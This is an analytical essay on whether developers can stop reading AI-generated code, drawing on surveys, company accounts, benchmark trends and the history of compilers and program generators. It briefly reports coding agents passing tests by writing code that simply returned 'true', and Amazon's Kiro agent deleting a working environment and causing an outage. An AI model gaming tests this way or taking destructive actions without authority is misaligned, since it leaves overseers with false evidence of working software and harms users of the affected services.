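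The newest company figures are bigger and less controlled. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Merged changes are a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can split one job into many small changes or do jobs that nobody would have paid for before. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in value in a survey about March 2026, but warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

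Two other surveys support that warning. Atlassian, which sells project management software, found that the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). By contrast, DX (2026), which sells tools for measuring developers' work, found that reported savings rose every quarter. Models improved over that year, so a real fall of the size Atlassian reports seems unlikely. Developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

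DORA found that AI adoption was associated with better code quality, but respondents rated the quality themselves. In the related AI capabilities model, DORA's *Survey Questions* defines adoption as a combination of reliance, trust and how often people turn to AI first. Someone who thinks highly of AI would score high on trust and would probably rate code quality highly too, even if the code were no better.

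*Let's talk about LLMs*, a sceptical essay by a web programmer, cites Frederick Brooks's estimate that five-sixths of the time on a software task is spent on things other than coding. If so, making code free and instant would make the task only 1.2 times as fast. That limit applied fairly well to tools that completed lines of code, but agents now also debug, write tests and help with plans. If AI made coding free and halved the time for everything else, the task would take 5/12 of the time, making it 2.4 times as fast. The gain then depends heavily on whether people still spend the same time on review.

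### More code for the same readers

Many developers admit that they don't always check AI-generated code. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), from a company that sells code-checking software, found that 72 percent of those who had tried AI coding tools used them daily, and that 42 percent of their code was AI-generated or AI-assisted. In the same survey, 96 percent did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project). Some of the others may check nearly everything, or leave the reading to a colleague. Still, many developers evidently skip checks even when they don't think it's safe to do so.

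Direct measurements of how closely people read code are rarer. Faros AI, another company that analyzes developers' work, compared teams in 2025 and found that those using AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests and that their reviews took 91 percent longer. Longer reviews can mean more careful reading or a longer wait in the queue. *Let's talk about LLMs* quotes a software company's chief executive as saying that a change Claude writes in 3 minutes instead of 30 may still wait five hours for a reviewer.

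DX reports that AI now writes more than half of merged code and that the average pull request has grown from 42 to 72 lines. It warns that reviewers are more likely to approve large pull requests without proper scrutiny. Suppose the number of changes at a company doubled, as it did at Spotify, and their average size grew from 42 to 72 lines. Reviewers would face 2 × 72/42, or about 3.4 times as many lines. Without more reviewers or more time, they could give each line only 29 percent as much attention as before.

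The leading AI companies generate much of their own code with AI. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, though engineers can approve code after either a careful reading or a glance. Anthropic gave more detail about its reviews in March 2026, when it released an AI review tool. It said that its engineers' code output had tripled in a year and that reviewers were skimming many pull requests rather than reading them properly. Only 16 percent of pull requests received substantive comments.

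### Teams that stopped reading on purpose

A few teams have gone further and made human review optional or forbidden it. In February 2026 OpenAI described an internal product that a small team had built over five months without writing any code by hand. The product had about a million lines of code, added in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. The engineers worked on documents that explained the project to the agents, automatically enforced rules about how its parts could depend on each other, and ways for an agent to run the product and look at the result.

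StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, set up a team in July 2025 with the rule that people should neither write nor review code. Its replacement for reading works roughly like this:

1. People describe scenarios, such as a user asking for access to a database and getting it.
2. The team stores the scenarios where the coding agents can't see them, because agents had passed ordinary tests by writing code that simply returned "true".
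3. Agents build copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira, so that simulated users can run thousands of scenarios without disturbing the real ones.
4. A language model judges what share of the runs would have satisfied the user.
5. The agents keep working until that share is high enough.

Hiding the scenarios deals with the kind of cheating that *ImpossibleBench* measured. But a scenario that nobody thought of goes untested, and a model that judges satisfaction can miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. The method was also expensive. StrongDM suggested spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $240,000 over 240 working days, which would pay for a lot of human code review. Model prices have been falling fast, so the high cost is probably temporary.

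Both accounts come from the teams themselves, and neither gives a fault rate to compare with that of a similar product whose code people had read. They show that a team can build working software this way, but not how safe it is.

### How well AI reviewers catch faults

After Anthropic began using its review tool, the share of its pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as wrong. That is a very low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't account for faults the tool missed. Anthropic still left approval of pull requests to people.

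Measuring how many bugs a reviewer misses requires changes with known bugs. Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, tested its product and four others on 50 such changes in July 2025. Its own caught 82 percent of the bugs, three others caught between 44 and 58 percent, and the last caught 6 percent. The test is weak evidence for the ranking because Greptile ran it and its own product won, and all five products have since moved to better models. Still, the wide spread suggests that the value of an AI review depends heavily on which product did it.

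Even a better reviewer may let more faults through if there is much more code. Suppose careful human reading used to catch 60 percent of faults and an AI reviewer catches 80 percent. For every 100 faults the company used to produce, 40 got through. With 3.4 times as much code and the same density of faults, it produces 340, and 68 get through. To keep the number at 40, the AI would have to catch about 88 percent.

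Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, used mostly automated code review when it rebuilt the web framework Next.js with AI in early 2026. One agent reviewed each pull request and another dealt with the comments. *Let's talk about LLMs* reports that the first public release could not run the basic default Next.js application, and that security researchers found a series of flaws. The agents had listed the features to rebuild and copied the tests for each, but they missed many tests that the original developers had added over the years after things went wrong. One missing test covered a faulty version of the code that runs before a page loads, which may check whether a visitor is allowed to see the page. Without that test, the feature looked fully tested, although nobody had established that it failed safely.

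### Failures and their causes

The Cloudflare release apparently had some human review as well. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is closer to a pure case of unread code. Its founder said he had written none of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found that anyone could read and change its database, which held about 1.5 million access tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses. The database lacked rules about which visitors could see what. A standard security scan would have found the problem, as would a competent reader who looked for those rules. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it, but could not take back any data that someone had already copied.

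Outages attributed to AI often turn out to involve something other than unread code. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a working environment in December 2025, interrupting a service for 13 hours in part of China. Nobody had reviewed the agent's action, but the problem wasn't unread program code. Amazon blamed permissions that an employee had set too broadly, and then required a second person's review before staff could get access to live systems.

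A handful of cases can't show that unread code causes more outages than code people have read. Companies seldom disclose whether anyone read the faulty lines, and human reviewers approve plenty of bugs. Broader data suggests strain on the systems that catch mistakes. CircleCI, which builds and tests changes for other companies, reported early in 2026 that 70.8 percent of runs on projects' main branches succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that the rate had recovered by August. Teams were running more checks on each change, though most were still not shipping any faster. A failed run means an automatic check caught a fault, so these figures are better evidence of wasted work than of harm to users.

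### When reading pays for itself

The best reason to read every line is that people know things about a project that the AI doesn't. In an example from the essay that compared AI to an unreliable compiler, an ugly bug fix may be right for a demonstration this afternoon but wrong for a component that has to last 20 years, and the prompt may not mention which it is for. Plausible code can then pass its tests and cause trouble much later. Reading the code also means that somebody understands the program when it breaks. But the same essay describes a "review cliff", where twenty lines of prompt produce 5,000 lines of code. A study of code reviews at Cisco in 2006 recommended reading fewer than 500 lines an hour, so reviewing that much code properly would take more than ten hours.

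The best argument for no longer reading AI-generated code is that those ten hours could go into tests that run on every later version, a second AI reviewer, or a system that undoes a bad release within minutes. Readers also get tired and miss things. Programmers made a similar choice when they stopped reading object code and put their effort into the source.

The two sides disagree mainly about what an error costs. Suppose reading a change costs *C*, catches a share *r* of the serious faults that other checks have missed, and each such fault would cost *L*. If a share *f* of changes contain one, reading pays when

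*f* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

With $50 of a programmer's time per change and a reader who catches half of these faults, the break-even value of *f* is 100/*L*:

| Software | Cost of a serious fault | Reading pays if more than this share of changes hides one |
|---|---|---|
| A brochure website | $200 | 50% |
| A company's internal reports | $10,000 | 1% |
| A system that holds customers' passwords | $1 million | 0.01% |

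The costs are invented, but they show how two sensible programmers can use the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Programmers who have stopped reading the code assume they will notice a fault quickly and be able to undo its effects, which is true of a broken button but not of leaked passwords. Those who read everything assume reading still works at the pace they can manage, but *r* falls with every extra thousand lines, so that assumption becomes doubtful. The calculation also leaves out the value of understanding the code, which is a reason to read any code that people will have to maintain.

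### Evidence or deadlines

A programmer may merge a change unread because the checks have proved reliable or because there is no time to read it. The reason affects which code goes unread. If programmers are relying on the checks, we would expect them to read less where tests are strong and mistakes do little harm, and to keep reading where mistakes do serious harm. If they are short of time, we would expect them to read least where there is most to read.

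Some of the data fits the first pattern. Nearly half of Stack Overflow's respondents said their trust depended on whether they could easily verify the output, and few used AI on live systems. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that manual checks still determine what reaches production. The customers who inspected FORTRAN's object programs before relying on the compiler did much the same.

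DX's warning about large pull requests fits the second pattern, because faults are easier to miss in a bigger change, so it deserves more attention. The gap in Sonar's survey between doubting the code and checking it also looks more like a result of time pressure than of earned confidence. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast episode, describes how this pressure can become self-reinforcing. An agent that finds unreliable tests in a project treats them as the project's convention and writes more of them, which weakens the checks people would need to read less of the code.

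Both patterns can occur in one company, and the order of events helps tell them apart. The FORTRAN group delayed its release until the compiler produced fast code, and customers came to depend on it afterwards. At Spotify, the number of changes more than doubled first, which prompted the company to review its tests, monitoring and ability to undo bad releases.

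## What the comparison with compilers can predict

Even if some programmers now rely on AI code before they have enough evidence for it, many people expect it to end up where compiled code did. Haldar wants programmers to learn from the earlier debate. *The Age-old Resistance to Generated Code* (2023) points out that programmers once made the same complaints about compilers, including slow code and lost control. Written out in full, the forecast goes like this:

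1. Programmers distrusted early compilers (a historical claim).
2. Compilers improved (historical).
3. The distrust faded because compilers improved (causal).
4. Programmers now distrust AI-generated code for similar reasons (a claim about the present).
5. AI will improve as compilers did (a prediction).
6. So this distrust will fade too (a prediction that relies on the causal claim).
7. And it should fade (a claim about what is justified).

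### Why distrust faded

The history is broadly right, though people tend to embellish it. Haldar writes that in a 1958 survey, more than half of all code running on IBM computers came from the FORTRAN compiler. He seems to mean the survey that Backus reported, which covered only 26 sites and measured how many of their problems they solved with FORTRAN, not how much code it produced. The distrust of early compilers was also narrower than today's distrust of AI-generated code, since it mainly concerned speed and not hidden mistakes.

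Better compilers were only one cause of the change. Standards, debuggers, cheaper machines and quick bug fixes all helped, and so did the arrival of new programmers. Haldar describes companies that turned ordinary employees into useful COBOL programmers within a few months. Newcomers who had never written assembly could lower the share of doubters without anyone changing their mind. Distrust of AI code could fade the same way, as people who have never read code start producing it, but that wouldn't be evidence that the code was good.

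Whether distrust should fade depends on the evidence that the code works and on who suffers when it fails. Das (2025) argues that many people gain more from solving complex problems than they lose from the few catastrophic failures, and gives the example of scientists who just want to model something. This argument is reasonable for a scientist who will bear the loss, but much weaker for a company that stores passwords, because a failure would also harm the people whose passwords it holds.

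Programmers' resistance to a tool also predicts very little by itself. If programmers scoffed at 90 percent of the tools that later succeeded and 90 percent of those that failed, their scoffing would be no evidence either way about whether a tool will succeed. The resistance to compilers is famous because compilers succeeded, so a fair comparison has to include tools that failed.

### Other attempts to automate programming

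In the 1980s, vendors of fourth-generation languages promised that people could state what data they wanted without working out how to get it. The consultant James Martin wrote a book about the idea, *Application Development Without Programmers*. Many companies used these languages for reports and simple database programs, but larger systems could run into the old problem of speed. In 1985 New Jersey's motor vehicle agency began using a system written in Ideal, a fourth-generation language. The system was too slow for the load, and programmers had to rewrite the busiest parts in COBOL.

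SQL, a database language often classed with this group, did far better. More than half of the respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used it. Someone who uses SQL to find every customer owing more than $1,000 lets the database decide whether to read the whole table or use an index. Hardly anyone checks that decision unless the query is slow.

The Last One, a program generator that went on sale in Britain in 1981, wrote programs in BASIC from its user's answers to a series of questions. Its name came from the claim that nobody would need to write another program after it. There seem to be no reliable sales figures, and it was largely forgotten within a few years. It was suited to simple programs that stored and retrieved records, and people soon had easier ways to do that. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) observed that spreadsheets and simple databases were already replacing many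 custom programs.

Generators lasted in narrower fields, such as sorting. Brooks says they worked there because a few parameters described the problem, many methods of solution were known, and people had worked out rules for choosing between them. Researchers who wanted to go further also started with narrow problems. *Research on Automatic Program Generation* describes a project that set out in 1971 to produce software directly from users' specifications, and began with programs that convert files from one format to another.

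Vendors of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools promised more. In the early 1980s Higher Order Software advertised USE.IT, a system in which developers drew specifications on a graphics terminal. The system checked the specifications for logical errors and, once the developers had corrected these, produced source code and documentation. The company argued that developers on ordinary projects wrote requirements, specifications, design and code in different languages, and that each translation added mistakes.

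Many companies bought CASE tools and then didn't use them. Chris Kemerer reported in 1992 that a year after their introduction, 70 percent of the tools were unused and another 25 percent were used by only one group. The tools took a long time to learn. And a tool that finds contradictions in a specification can't check whether the customer wants what the specification describes.

In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, Thomas (2025) thinks that second problem ruined many projects of the period. Teams passed ever more detailed specifications from one phase to the next, but nobody could say accurately what they wanted, so small mistakes grew. He cites a 1995 report in which almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. Those figures cover the whole industry, so they can't show how much of the failure came from specifications.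 Thomas expects the same trouble if companies use AI to remove programmers, because people will again ask for things they haven't thought through.

Model-driven development revived the idea of programming with diagrams. In 2001 the Object Management Group, a standards body, proposed that developers draw a model of a system and let tools turn it into code for their machines. Jon Whittle, John Hutchinson and Mark Rouncefield reported in 2014 that the approach might be more common than people thought, but that developers rarely generated whole systems with it. Often a tool produced part of a program and people wrote the rest. If they also edited the generated code, the diagram no longer matched the program, and regenerating the code could erase their edits. The approach did better in control software, where engineers already used diagrams with exact meanings. Aviation developers, for example,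 can use the code generator in SCADE, a tool from that field, without reviewing its output.

SQL, sorting generators and SCADE resemble compilers in that their input has an exact meaning and users normally correct the input instead of editing the output. AI coding usually has neither advantage. Das finds that his objections to AI apply almost point by point to early compilers, but he considers the editing of output a fundamental difference. Teams keep AI-generated code and modify it, which is like keeping a compiler's binary output and editing that.

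AI coding agents can avoid a problem that model-driven tools had. Those tools generated code from diagrams, so regenerating the code could overwrite programmers' hand edits unless they also updated the diagram. An agent can read the current code before changing it, so it can preserve hand edits without needing a diagram. The drawback is that people have no higher-level text to read instead of the code.

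### Parnas and Brooks on "automatic programming"

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for the missile shield the United States was planning. He didn't think automatic programming would help. In a passage Brooks quotes, he called it "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available". Parnas argued that writing a specification is simply programming if it describes a method, and that a program generated from a description of only the result will usually be very inefficient.

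Current models largely avoid this dilemma. The specification for sorting customers described only the result, and a model can easily choose a fast method. Brooks also found it hard to imagine how generators could spread from fields like sorting to ordinary software, where few problems can be described with a handful of parameters. Language models can generate ordinary software because they learned from vast amounts of existing code, so nobody had to write the rules for choosing a method.

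Brooks's other doubt, that better tools could remove the hard part of building software, has lasted better. He thought the hard part was deciding what to say, and that even a perfect proof could only establish that a program met its specification. *Let's talk about LLMs* applies his reasoning to language models. If a share *a* of the work is expressing decisions that people have already made, then removing all of it makes the work 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least 90 percent. The essay suggests that even a doubling is probably out of reach in many mature fields, and says that consistent gains of ten times or more would prove it wrong.

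This limit matters less for trust than for productivity. Programmers came to rely on FORTRAN even though it cut the total cost of a typical job at General Motors by a factor of only 2½.

Models can also help people decide what a system should do. Parnas recognized that people often can't settle this until they have tried one, and Brooks recommended prototypes for that reason. An agent can build three versions of an order form in an afternoon for the sales staff to choose from. But people learn only about what they happen to try. The staff may pick the best-looking form without finding out what it does when a customer's name is missing, or who else can read the orders.

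### Evidence that arrives and expires quickly

Programmers had years to get to know a compiler. FORTRAN kept the same standard for more than a decade, and GCC has one major release a year. AI models change much faster. METR tracks them by their time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about tenfold between one major GCC release and the next.

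The trend is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But an error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

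Fast progress in AI helps people gather evidence, because agents built on better models can write test generators, search for bugs and attempt proofs faster. Regehr's 400,000 random tests of a repaired compiler took a couple of nights, whereas FORTRAN's users spent months finding its early faults by running their own programs. A popular model also gets more use in a week than the first FORTRAN compiler got in its lifetime.

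The same progress makes evidence about any one model go out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Forecasts go out of date too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded in March that her January predictions were already much too conservative. By then METR's tests were nearly too easy for the best model, whose estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

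New tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost a million dollars. Those tasks would test whether a model succeeds half the time, but code that nobody reads needs to be right far more often. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, a tester needs 299 tasks without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. Having two people attempt each of 299 32-hour tasks would take about 19,000 hours. If the work lasted six months, the time horizon of the best models would more than triple in that time.

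Test tasks are also tidier than real work, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks inside the company. Of those that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, and was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves their answers to users.

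*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam calculates that benchmark trends implied the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes. The size of the gap is doubtful, because he derived the benchmark figure from a general index of AI ability and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The claim that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do is more believable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

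AI models' judgment is also improving, though from a lower level. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI models and found none of them useful. But they rated newer models borderline at this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below the required standard.

A team can avoid much of this problem by collecting evidence about its program instead of the model. A good set of tests still works after the team changes models, and a proof stays valid as long as the program it covers doesn't change. Compiler users rarely needed to do this as thoroughly, because evidence about one release of GCC applied to everybody's programs and stayed useful for years.

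### Conditional predictions

If trust in AI code grows for the same reasons as trust in compilers did, it should grow unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that faster progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Within programming, some results are much easier to check than others.

| Condition | Prediction | Sign to look for |
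|---|---|---|
| An exact specification or an older program settles the right answer, and people can quickly undo a fault | Unread code becomes normal here first, for example in file converters, translations of old programs and speed improvements to well-tested code | Projects' written rules stop requiring human approval for these changes, and emergency repairs don't become more common |
| People disagree about the right answer, or a fault does lasting harm | Unread code becomes normal here last, for example in rules for paying benefits, access to medical records and new safety equipment | Rules still require a named reviewer after models do well on related benchmarks |
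| Models keep changing every few months | Teams put their trust in checks more than in particular models | Teams switch models without rereading the code, and customers ask for a program's test records |
| Buyers can't test each new model themselves | Independent testing services appear, with secret tasks that they replace regularly | Contracts require a test result for the exact version of the model |
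| Companies have to pay for faults in code they haven't read | Insurers start to ask how companies check it | Premiums are lower for companies with independent tests or proofs |
| Specifications become complete enough to generate a program again from scratch | People read and edit the specification and treat the code as object code | Teams no longer store the generated code or edit it by hand |

Records of failed releases would be better evidence for any of these than surveys of stated trust, because programmers can distrust AI and still merge its code unread. *Let's talk about LLMs* points out that DORA's 2025 report linked AI adoption to less stable releases, meaning that more of them needed immediate repair or unplanned follow-up work. If that link persists while teams read less of the code, they are relying on AI before their checks are good enough. Fewer failures as teams read less would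 suggest that the checks were working.

The comparison with compilers would be weakened if, for example, companies stopped reading AI-written code that controls payments or medical records, without using exact specifications or independent checks, and serious faults didn't increase. Models would then have become dependable on vague requests, more like an excellent colleague than a compiler, and the grounds for trusting compilers would matter much less for AI-generated code.

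Programmers could also keep reading AI-generated code even if checks become excellent and faults rare. That would suggest they read it mainly to understand their own systems. Compiler users never had to give up that understanding, because they could still read the source code.

The comparison would also fail to predict how programmers behave if unread code spread fastest where checks were weakest. Deadlines and cost would then explain the spread better than evidence does, and widespread reliance on AI code would be weak evidence that anyone had good reason to trust it.
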